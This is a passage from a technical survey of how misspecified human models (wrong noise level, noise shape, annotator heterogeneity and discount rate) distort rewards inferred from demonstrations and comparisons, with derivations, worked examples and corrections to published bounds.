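*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies rewards fitted to demonstrations by maximum likelihood. It measures reward error by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and model error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one.

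Their first theorem is negative. Take any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any finite dataset and any ε above 0. There is a demonstrator whose policy stays within ε of the model in every state and for every parameter value, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one in its state. Yet the squared reward error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter vectors. (The proof only supports a quarter in general, since an estimate in the middle of an interval is never further from the truth than half the interval's length.)

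The proof changes the assumed model at a single parameter value, far from the learner's estimate. At that value, the person strongly favours tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence barely changes, but they contain all the recorded actions, so that value explains the data best. In Hong and colleagues' example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a low θ makes low numbers rewarding. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when θ is below 0.001 they hugely overvalue a tiny interval around one high number. A learner who sees only that high number infers a θ near 1 when the true θ is near 0.

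Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias applies only to the exact actions in the dataset and leaves nearly identical actions improbable. Another reason to discount the example is that this person would almost never produce the dataset. "Most likely" here refers to probability density, and the intervals are so narrow that the person almost never acts inside them.

### A linear bound, and the assumption behind it

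Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity. The log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 in every direction, so it has at most one peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. Then

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s [ KL(π*(· | s) ‖ π̃(· | s)) ]

Here θ̃ is the estimate, θ* the truth, π* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one, both at θ*. The average on the right covers only the states that the person visits, so mistakes about other states, or about how the person would act with a different reward, do not increase the bound. The bound on the squared reward error is linear in KL divergence, which is roughly quadratic in small differences between probabilities. Halving those differences therefore roughly halves the bound on the unsquared error.

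The published proof has a flaw in its last step. It drops a term as if it were a KL divergence and so could not be negative, but the term averages over the person's actions under θ* a ratio that concerns θ̃, and it can be negative. With unlimited data, a shorter argument (a derivation, not a published result) repairs the bound. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood. Because θ̃ minimises L, strong convexity gives

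(c/2) ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̃)

By the decomposition above, the right-hand side is the KL divergence at θ* minus the KL divergence at the best fit, so it is at most the KL divergence at θ*. This version requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, and only on average over the data. This helps because the learner chooses the model and can examine it.

Hong and colleagues interpret the assumption to mean that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter grows, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter grows further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not turn them towards vanilla. Sequential tasks can break this rule, as Hong and colleagues show with a 3 × 3 grid. Going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

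If the only alternative is worth 6, the Boltzmann model predicts "up" 88 per cent of the time for θ = 2, 27 per cent for θ = 5 and 88 per cent for θ = 8. The likelihood therefore has two equal peaks. Data from other states may make one peak higher, but a slight error in the human model can reverse which is higher. The estimate then jumps by 6, so reward error no longer grows steadily with model error.

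### Which demonstration models are log-concave

The problem in this example comes from taking the larger value, and the optimal Q-values in the Boltzmann model contain such maxima. Even if the reward is linear in θ, the maximum of several linear functions is convex, and this convexity can outweigh the concavity of the rest of the formula. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by making the optimal Q-value linear in the parameters. Their likelihood is then concave, but fitting it gives a Q-function, and the learner still needs the discount rate and the transition probabilities to compute the reward from it.

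For maximum-entropy demonstrators with a linear reward, the average likelihood is concave. The derivation is short. Set the entropy weight to 1 and let V_soft(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)). Then log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). If we weight each step by γ^t and add up along a trajectory, the soft values of all later states cancel on average:

E[ Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] − V_soft(s_0)

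The first term on the right is linear in θ and V_soft is convex, so the right-hand side is concave. The cancellation requires the learner to have the right discount rate and transition probabilities. The bound also requires strong concavity, so changing θ in any direction must change the predicted behaviour.

The optimality model's likelihood has no useful curvature. If several actions are optimal and the person picks among them evenly, the likelihood is constant over whole regions of θ, as with the puddle penalties of 3 and 300, and jumps at the borders between regions. The model also gives any mistake probability zero, so if the person ever makes one, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound does not limit the reward error.

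### Experiments with simulated and real demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward error stays small under biases not designed to be harmful. Their gridworlds have 8 × 4 cells with walls, lava, a goal and a nearer waypoint. An agent that stops at the waypoint collects 1 per step, and one that reaches the goal collects θ, whose true value is 3. The longer route to the goal is risky because each move has a 30 per cent chance of going astray. In three layouts with different waypoint positions, the learner searched 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrator's state visits exactly, which eliminated sampling error. Reward error grew less than proportionally with KL divergence, both for short-sighted demonstrators and for those who underestimated how often moves go astray.

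They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Here θ is the pad's horizontal position, and the assumed model is a nearly optimal policy trained by reinforcement learning. They simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engines, and they also simulated novices by stopping the training early. They made each estimate from 10,000 observations and repeated it on 10 independent datasets. Again, the reward error was smaller when the divergence was smaller.

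In the human experiment, ten people played a version of the game with discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then mixed this policy into the nearly optimal assumed model in growing proportions. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the assumed model became more human. They found the same pattern when they fixed the assumed model and varied the demonstrator instead.

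These results are encouraging about ordinary biases, but the tests were easy. Each infers a single number within a narrow range. No candidate reward in the gridworld makes lava attractive or the goal worth less than the waypoint, so the worst confusions cannot occur. In the human experiment, the assumed model also moves straight towards the true policy. A researcher who improves a model of people may instead correct one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting.

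### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible

Skalse and Abate reject Euclidean distance as a measure of reward error because it can be tiny for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition" and say nobody has established that it is plausible.

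Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They call the uniqueness assumption rather strong and treat identifiability as a separate question. They recommend better measures of reward similarity for future work and expect that an assumption weaker than log-concavity would suffice. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound where log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

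The two theories can nevertheless agree on every fact of a case. In the earlier example of a single state, one action pays 0.01 or −0.01 and the other pays 0. If a person has the first reward but behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts for the second, the KL divergence is 0.00005. The curvature there is 0.25, so the linear bound allows a squared error of 2/0.25 × 0.00005 = 0.0004. The actual error is 0.02, which looks negligible, and its square is 0.0004, so the bound holds. But the STARC distance is 1, because the preferred action has changed.

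A short derivation connects the two measures. The map from R to its shortest equivalent version c(R) is an orthogonal projection, so it cannot lengthen differences, and it follows that

d(R*, R̂) ≤ ‖R* − R̂‖₂ / ‖c(R*)‖₂

Euclidean bounds are therefore informative about policy orderings whenever the true reward is not close to indifference.

The remaining disagreement is about scope. Skalse and Abate's guarantee must hold in the worst case, whereas Hong and colleagues fix one true reward and average over the data that one person would generate. Their small reward families also settle most of the identifiability problem in advance, since the gridworld learner is given the values of lava and the waypoint. If a player also disliked long walks, no value of θ could express that, and the bound would not cover the resulting error. Hong and colleagues' optimistic result is the relevant one for a designer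 who can defend the choice of family, but Skalse and Abate's caution seems right when the form of the preferences is unknown.

### The curvature bound for comparisons

Comparisons under the logistic model have better-behaved likelihoods than most demonstrations. The bound below is a derivation. Let the reward be linear in known features, and for each pair i let x_i be the difference between the feature totals of the two clips. With β = 1, the model predicts that the person prefers the first clip with probability σ(θ·x_i), where σ now stands for the logistic function. Let p_i be the person's actual probability, whatever process produces it. The matrix of second derivatives of the average negative log-likelihood is

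(1/n) Σ_i σ'(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, with σ'(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The Hessian of the loss does not depend on the person's probabilities, so the loss is convex however the person behaves, and the likelihood cannot have a second peak. The loss is strongly convex if the feature differences span the space and the value gaps θ·x_i stay bounded.

Let e_i = p_i − σ(θ*·x_i) be the error in the predicted label probability. At the best fit θ̂ the first derivative is zero, which gives

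Σ_i [σ(θ̂·x_i) − σ(θ*·x_i)] x_i = Σ_i e_i x_i

Let κ be the smallest slope σ' over the range of true and inferred gaps. If we multiply both sides by θ̂ − θ* and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we get

RMS error in value gaps ≤ (RMS error in label probabilities) / κ

where RMS is the root mean square over the pairs. Dividing further by √λ bounds the error in θ itself, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x_i x_iᵀ. If some combination of features never differs between the clips, such as a constant reward per move in clips of equal length, λ is 0 and the answers carry no information about it.

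The slope falls quickly as comparisons become lopsided. The last column of the table gives the gap that a learner infers when the person picks the better clip one percentage point less often than the model predicts:

| True value gap | Better clip preferred | Curvature | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 4.37 |

The same error can shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, which changes the relative values of features as well as the scale of the reward. For example, a learner might estimate one feature, worth 6 per unit, only from pairs with a reward gap of 6, and another, worth 2 per unit, only from pairs with a gap of 2. With the same one-percentage-point error in both choice probabilities, it infers values of 4.37 and 1.91. An agent would then choose five units of the second feature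 over two of the first, though their true values are 10 and 12.

The earlier argument for longer clips holds only up to a certain length. Suppose each clip repeats one action n times, and the two actions differ in reward by r per move. A small label error e changes the inferred r by about e/(n σ'(nr)). This change is smallest when the total gap nr is about 1.5, where the person picks the better clip 82 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, lengthening the clips makes the estimate of r more sensitive to label errors, even if the person's errors do not increase.

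The same curvature arises when a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses between two actions, so rewards inferred from near-perfect people's demonstrations are just as sensitive to errors in the human model. A researcher can choose which clips to compare, but the task determines which choices a demonstration contains.

### Published bounds for comparisons

The same curvature, κ, appears in the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for a correct logistic model. With n comparisons and d features, their bound on the RMS error in value gaps is of order √(d/n)/κ, apart from a regularisation term. (Their lemma evaluates κ at half the largest possible gap, but their proof uses the full gap, which is correct.) Sampling error and modelling error thus both grow as κ shrinks, but only sampling error falls with more data. When people compare whole trajectories, the largest possible gap grows with the trajectory's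 length, and κ falls exponentially with it.

Good data coverage matters even when the human model is correct. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions in which acting on the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1, because the data hardly cover some of the actions. They address this by penalising actions whose reward is uncertain. For rewards that are not linear in θ, as in most neural networks, their error bound contains a term that more data do not remove, and they leave open whether a better bound exists.

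*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains the step from label probabilities to rewards in its simplest form. With rewards between 0 and 1, the slope of the label probability as a function of the reward difference is at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, so small errors in predicted probabilities imply small errors in reward differences. The lemma bounds squared errors using a factor of 2e, about 5.4, but the argument requires (2e)², about 30. Correcting this changes the constant but not the rate.

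*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives the closest published result on misspecification. The learner cannot observe the environment's true state, so it estimates the state from observations with an imperfect model and computes each clip's features from those estimates. The person's answers still follow the logistic model, applied to the features a perfect model would give.

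The resulting bound has a sampling term, a mismatch term and a regularisation term. The first two contain the factor 1/κ, and only the sampling term shrinks with more comparisons. With the paper's choice of regularisation, the mismatch and regularisation terms together scale with the square root of the error in the state estimates, so halving their sum requires cutting the state error to about a quarter. The actual reward error may fall faster than this upper bound. For a given state error ε, the sampling term falls to the size of the other two combined after a number of comparisons of order 1/ε, up to constants and logarithms. Beyond that point, a better model of the environment improves the guarantee more than further comparisons do.

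## Wrong noise level

Nobody knows in advance how often a person will choose badly, so the β that a learner assumes is nearly always somewhat wrong. In the simplest case this does no harm, because a larger or smaller reward absorbs the error. (Except where a named source gives them, the algebra and worked figures below are derivations, not published findings.)

### A constant error only rescales the reward

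Let β* be the person's noise level and β the learner's assumption. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the log-odds of choosing action a over action b are β*[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]. The learner explains the same log-odds as β times a difference in Q-values, so it needs differences that are β*/β times as large. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every optimal Q-value by that number, and therefore

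R̂ = (β*/β) R*

fits the data exactly. Any other reward that fits differs from this one only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. If the walker on the grid has β = 1 and the learner assumes 3, the learner infers a goal worth 3.33 and a puddle that costs 1, which leaves the policy ordering unchanged.

A maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy depends only on R/α, the reward divided by the entropy weight, because dividing the objective by α does not change which policy maximises it. A learner that assumes the weight is α̂ therefore infers the true reward multiplied by α̂/α. For comparisons, the log-odds are β* times the difference in partial returns. Partial returns are sums of rewards, so a learner that assumes β instead of β* infers the true reward multiplied by β*/β.

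Skalse and Abate prove that the two noisy models of demonstrations tolerate a wrong noise level but no other error, if the learned reward must rank all policies exactly as the true one does. For a Boltzmann learner, the demonstrator must also be Boltzmann, with the same discount rate and transition probabilities, but can have any β. The β can differ between reward functions, as when someone takes more care because more is at stake, if it is the same in every state. The theorem for maximum-entropy learners is the same, with α in place of β. A Boltzmann learner therefore cannot safely interpret maximum-entropy demonstrations, although the formulas look similar. The logistic model of comparisons tolerates a wrong β and a few other errors, such as the one described earlier of crediting a clip for the progress it makes.

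### When the size of the reward matters

The argument assumes that the learner can infer a reward of any size, but often it cannot. Suppose the learner already knows that the goal on the grid pays 10 and only has to infer the puddle penalty from the walker's choices at S. The walker has β = 1 and goes down, taking the detour, 78 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.29. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 concludes that the detour's return is 2.58 higher than the puddle path's. It cannot change the goal reward, so it raises the puddle penalty from 3 to 4.29. An agent with this reward would avoid the puddle even if the only dry route were two moves longer than the detour, although crossing would be slightly better under the true penalty of 3.

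Knowing the goal's reward also makes it possible to estimate β from the walker's mistakes at F, where going up is worth 1.9 more than going left regardless of the puddle's penalty. When no part of the reward is known, the data determine only the product of β and the reward's size.

Other learners fix the length of the reward's weight vector. Suppose the length is 1 and the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.6. Half of the comparisons show clips that differ by one unit of the first feature, and half show clips that differ by three units of the second. The person answers with β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the best fit has weights of about 0.45 and 0.89, so the learner wrongly values the second feature more than the first. It cannot lengthen the vector to explain such reliable answers, so it shifts weight towards the feature with the larger differences.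 If the person instead answers with β = 0.5 and the learner assumes β = 2, the best fit is about 0.99 and 0.16.

With little data, the learner's prior also sets a scale for the weights. Suppose the learner puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ on each weight. How the most probable reward ranks the options then depends on β and τ only through their product. Assuming twice the true β therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling τ. It weakens the prior, so the person's mistakes affect the estimate more.

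For example, a learner is 90 per cent sure that one clip is better than another by 2, and gives the other 10 per cent to its being worse by 2. The clip is in fact better by 2, but the person comparing them has β = 0.25 and gives the wrong answer twice in a row, which happens about one time in seven. A learner that knows this β is still 77 per cent sure that the clip is better, but one that assumes β = 1 is only 14 per cent sure. More answers would eventually correct the second learner.

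The size of the reward matters again if later training includes a penalty on change. Developers usually train a language model to maximise a learned reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the model they started with, π_ref. The best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, the better one is worth 1 more, and λ is 0.5. With the true reward, training raises the share of the better answer to 88 per cent. If the learner assumed half the true β, the reward is twice as large, the share becomes 98 per cent, and the divergence from the starting model rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The STARC distance is 0 throughout. The extra movement is harmless in this example, but where the learned reward has other errors, the model also moves further towards those. A developer who chooses λ by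 inspecting the trained model's answers can largely compensate.

### Experiments with a wrong β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested a wrong β with little data and rewards of fixed length, where theory predicts harm. Their agents crossed a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal in the corner. Each reward function was a vector of length 1, with one number for each of four colours. The learner chose among 1,000 such vectors after seeing five demonstrations, five comparisons of trajectories, or five emergency stops, in which the person picks when the robot should halt.

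Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners on feedback from simulated people with various noise levels. One learner always assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and the third estimated it in a calibration round, in which the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. These estimates were off by about 0.05 on average. The researchers measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent misses if it follows the inferred reward. When people were much noisier than β = 1, the learner that assumed this value did clearly worse than the other two, which performed about equally well. When people were less noisy, its regret was similar to theirs, although its squared error in the reward was higher.

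Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available. Their theoretical argument has two parts, and only the first is sound. If a person makes a choice that loses L, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βL), so a learner with a high β may rule out the true reward after one mistake. The second part claims that when people choose perfectly, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a person whose true reward weights are (0.8, 0.6) correctly picks a clip that differs from the other only in having one more unit of the first feature, the weights of length 1 that make this choice most probable are (1, 0) for every positive β. The earlier example, in which the learner reversed the two features, also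 shows that a low β is not always safe. The advice is reasonable when data are scarce, because that is when overconfidence does the most damage.

A fitted β can also partly compensate for other errors in the human model. For simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and gave too much weight to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so only the first figure differs clearly from the others. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. The best β for them varied from one reward function to another, so a β fitted on some reward functions did not carry over to others.

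The noise level also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Demonstrations gave the most information about the reward when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when people were noisy, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy demonstrator chooses from all possible trajectories and often picks one that reveals little about the reward, whereas the learner can choose an informative pair of clips for the person to compare. When β differs between sources, it also determines how much weight each source receives.

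Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small. The calibration also requires people to pursue an assigned reward function, and they may make different mistakes when pursuing their own.

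A change in the person's real noise level can matter too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons to correct an existing reward function and varied the noise in simulated answers. Performance suffered when β fell by half, but not when it fell by about a tenth. If people label a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, halving β lowers that figure to 75 per cent. The loss in performance could be because noisier answers carry less information or because the existing reward function already has a scale.

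### Noise of the wrong shape

Scaling cannot absorb an error in the form of the noise. Suppose three options have utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and a person with β = 1 answers one question in ten at random:

| True gap | Better option preferred, logistic model | With 10% random answers | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |

If the data contain only comparisons with the worst option, the learner infers utilities of 0, 1.68 and 2.65, which are in the right order but wrongly spaced. An even gamble between the best and worst options is truly worth as much as the middle one, but the learned reward values the gamble at 1.32 and the middle option at 1.68. However large the true gap between two options, the inferred gap cannot exceed 2.94, because the person never picks the better option more than 95 per cent of the time.

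Demonstrations distort the spacing between utilities in the opposite direction. If the same person chooses among all three options at once and again acts at random one time in ten, a Boltzmann learner infers utilities of 0, 1.07 and 2.84. Most choices of the worst option are random, so the learner underestimates how bad it is. An even gamble between the best and worst options is now worth 1.42, more than the middle option. With the same reward and the same rate of random choices, a learner trained on comparisons becomes too cautious, while one trained on demonstrations becomes too fond of gambles.

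Whether the fit still ranks the options correctly depends on the data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that if every pair appears equally often and each option has its own utility, the logistic fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. This is because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average chance of winning matches the data, apart from a small regularisation term, and this chance rises with the option's utility. Random answers shrink each advantage without reversing it, so the better option keeps the higher Borda count. The same holds for any noise in which the chance of preferring one option rises steadily with the utility gap.

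The learner can rank options in the wrong order if some pairs are missing from the data. Suppose the example also includes an option worth 3.5, which is compared only with the option worth 2. The learner infers a gap of 1.30 between them and adds it to 1.68, its value for the option worth 2, to get 2.98. The option worth 4, which is compared only with the worst option, still gets 2.65, so the learner wrongly ranks it below the option worth 3.5.

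A restricted reward class can also reverse the order, because large gaps again shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, as in the earlier example of two features. If one feature is worth 4 per unit and another 2, and the comparisons test one unit at a time, the inferred reward is 8.39 for five units of the second and 7.94 for three units of the first, although the true rewards are 10 and 12. Rewards in a trajectory add up in the same way, so the order can reverse even when every step has its own free parameter.

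A learner that knows the rate of random answers can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. If each label has a probability ε of being the wrong way round, the corrected loss is

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(labels as given) − ε L(labels reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

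and its average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. Random answers to 10 per cent of questions correspond to ε = 0.05. Too high an estimate of ε can be worse than no correction. With ε = 0.1, the inferred gap for a true gap of 2 is 2.56, and for a true gap of 4 it grows without limit, because no logistic probability can explain an answer that is right more often than the assumed flips permit.

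Whether noise has the assumed shape also matters when interpreting recent experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used logistic noise that changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels. The results still followed the square-root-logarithmic trend predicted by its theory, though the fit was slightly looser. According to the theory, the trend appears under such noise only with more comparisons. Noise of the assumed shape thus mainly increases the amount of data needed.

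Uniformly random labels don't match the pattern of human errors, but moderate amounts of them do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model that scored 0.843 on the RewardBench benchmark with clean labels scored 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, 0.757 when half were random, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reports larger losses from label errors added to comparisons for simulated control tasks. Some existing methods lost up to 73 per cent of their performance on some datasets at error rates of up to 20 per cent. The paper's own method, which rewards similarity to preferred trajectories as a group, stayed stable up to that rate, but every method got worse at 40 per cent. Uniform errors do not reverse the majority answer for any pair, so limited data and limited reward models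 probably explain much of the loss.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap in learned reward for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion needed 33 per cent. At 10 per cent, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A smaller gap can be harmless rescaling, though Wu treats it as a loss of signal that accuracy doesn't show. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers is a better test, because it depends only on the order of the rewards. The benefit of picking shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50 per cent, even though the corrupted models' scores still rose.

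Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, almost none of the signal remained, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising because, in the logistic model, reversing a label changes its probability far more when the reward gap is large than when it is small. Until someone explains the result, it is safer to treat it as specific to these networks and this dataset than as a general rule.

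### Noise that varies by state, question or person

People are more careful in some situations than in others, so β may depend on the state. If a learner assumes β = 1 everywhere when it learns from demonstrations, the optimal advantages it infers are β(s) times the true ones. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 whatever β(s) is, so the optimal policies stay the same, but the ordering of other policies may change.

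On the grid, suppose the walker is careful at S, with β = 3, and has β = 1 elsewhere. Stepping into the puddle from S lowers the return by 1.29, but the learner infers 3.87. Stepping into it from E lowers the return by 3, or 2.43 when discounted from the start, and the learner infers this correctly. The learner therefore ranks the path down to D, across to E and up through the puddle, which has a true return of 4.86, higher than the path straight through the puddle, which has a true return of 6.

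When some comparisons are noisier than others, the learner can fail to rank the best option first. Suppose clips A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and A is so complicated that people judge it with β = 0.2, while they compare B and C with β = 1. They prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time, A to C 65 per cent and B to C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, but the learner ranks B first because B wins more often on average (67 per cent, against 60 per cent for A). Being hard to judge moves an option's estimated reward towards the middle. If the same people chose one of the three clips in a demonstration, and the difficulty only lowered β equally for all actions in that state, A would still be the most frequent choice.

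*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models question-dependent noise by assuming that people follow the logistic model and that outside factors then reverse some labels. A neural network estimates the probability of a reversal from the content of each pair. This network needs firm restrictions, because if the reversal probability could take any value for any pair, every reward function with a large enough gap between the two options in each pair would fit the answers, even one that ranks the options in the opposite order.

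Sometimes people share a reward function but differ in β. If the learner ignores this, the pooled answers have the wrong shape, because careless people flatten the response to large gaps. (The example with 10 per cent random answers is the case in which one person in ten has β = 0.) The order still survives if all pairs appear equally often. With a record of who answered, the learner can do better. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that give each annotator u a separate noise level γ_u:

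P(u prefers i to j) = σ(γ_u (s_i − s_j))

where s_i is the quality of option i. Answers from someone with a small γ_u are nearly random, so they have little influence on the estimate. But a careful person whose reward is unrelated to everyone else's also agrees with the majority about half the time, and so receives a small γ_u too. The model then discards a minority's values as noise.

Labellers often disagree. Rajaram and colleagues put the rate of disagreement at around 25 per cent, and in *Whose Gold?* (2026) two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. Two pools of annotators in that study still ranked six language models in the same order, partly because there were so few models. The same disturbance would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86.

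### People with different rewards

When annotators want different things, the Borda-count theorem still describes what the learner infers, but this is no longer anyone's reward function. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 when they see this information and 20 per cent gain 10. Users then gain 1.2 on average. But if everyone answers according to their own interest, 80 per cent of the answers are against including the information, and the learner infers that including it is 1.39 worse than leaving it out.

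An option's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks in each person's ordering, so it does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the learned reward ranks options in the same order as average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The distributions differ when people agree about some options and split over others, as with the Pell Grant.

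Demonstrations aggregate people by a different rule. In a single state, a Boltzmann learner reproduces the pooled frequency of each action. If people rarely make mistakes, it therefore ranks actions by how many people like each one best, which is plurality voting. Suppose a population has these preferences:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
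| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

The learner infers the order A, C, B from demonstrations. It infers the reverse order, B, C, A, from comparisons, because most people prefer B to each of the others. The STARC distance between the inferred rewards is above 0.99, even though both datasets came from the same people and nobody made a mistake.

In longer tasks, demonstrations have a further problem, because people's rewards influence which states they visit. If half of the walkers on a grid avoid puddles and the other half enjoy them, almost all the choices the learner observes inside puddles come from those who enjoy them. With comparisons, a researcher can avoid this by assigning questions at random.

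*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a population, and that rankings of at least three options are needed. For example, if half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. The same happens if the population is spread evenly over all six possible orders. Demonstrations distinguish these two populations, because nobody in the first chooses B when all three options are available.

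Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied pooling in real data. In one public dataset, half of the comparisons ask which chatbot answer is more helpful and half ask which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also trained a model that estimates a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of one number, and used the low end of that range as a cautious score:

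| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of utilities | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of utilities, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The estimated ranges also showed the mixture. Differences between answers explained 63 and 53 per cent of the variation in utility for the two separate sets of labels, but only 41 per cent for the combined set. The cautious score works well here because the aim is to avoid harm. It would not help with the Pell Grant, where low-income students need the disputed answer.

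A more flexible reward model can still average people's preferences. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined four reward models, with weights that depend on the trajectory, and trained them on labels from up to 100 people. The combined model had the highest average score in all three groups of robot tasks, though not the highest score on every task. But it gives each trajectory the same score whoever is judging, so it cannot represent two people who disagree about the same pair.

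Response times can supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until the person chooses, and accumulates faster when the preference is stronger. This model reduces to the logistic one if response times are ignored, but using them lets the learner estimate the population's average reward without knowing who gave which answer. The estimate also assumes that quick answers indicate strong preferences and not, for example, haste.

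## Wrong discount rate

A wrong noise level usually only rescales the inferred reward, but a wrong discount rate can change which behaviour it favours. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. In inverse reinforcement learning, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts it, the discount rate is a free parameter that a learner must either assume or fit. Fitting it to demonstrations from a single environment fails unless the learner also restricts the reward, because the Boltzmann model can fit almost any policy at any discount. (As before, the algebra and worked figures are derivations unless a named source gives them.)

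### The theorem for demonstrations

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every human model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping at its own discount rate, including the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. If the learner assumes a different discount rate from the person's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 in STARC distance, however close the two rates are. The environment need only have a state in which the choice of action affects what happens next. Since almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, the guarantee is hardly better than for a reward picked at random.

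The appendix to the theorem has an example with three states, to which we can add numbers. A person at the start can go to the end directly or through a middle state. The direct route gives a reward of 1. The longer route gives 0 for the first move and 1.05 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the longer route is worth 0.945, so the person prefers the direct one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the longer route is worth about 1.04, so the person would prefer it.

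Now add 0.9x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. This is potential shaping at discount 0.9, so it leaves the return of the long route at that discount unchanged:

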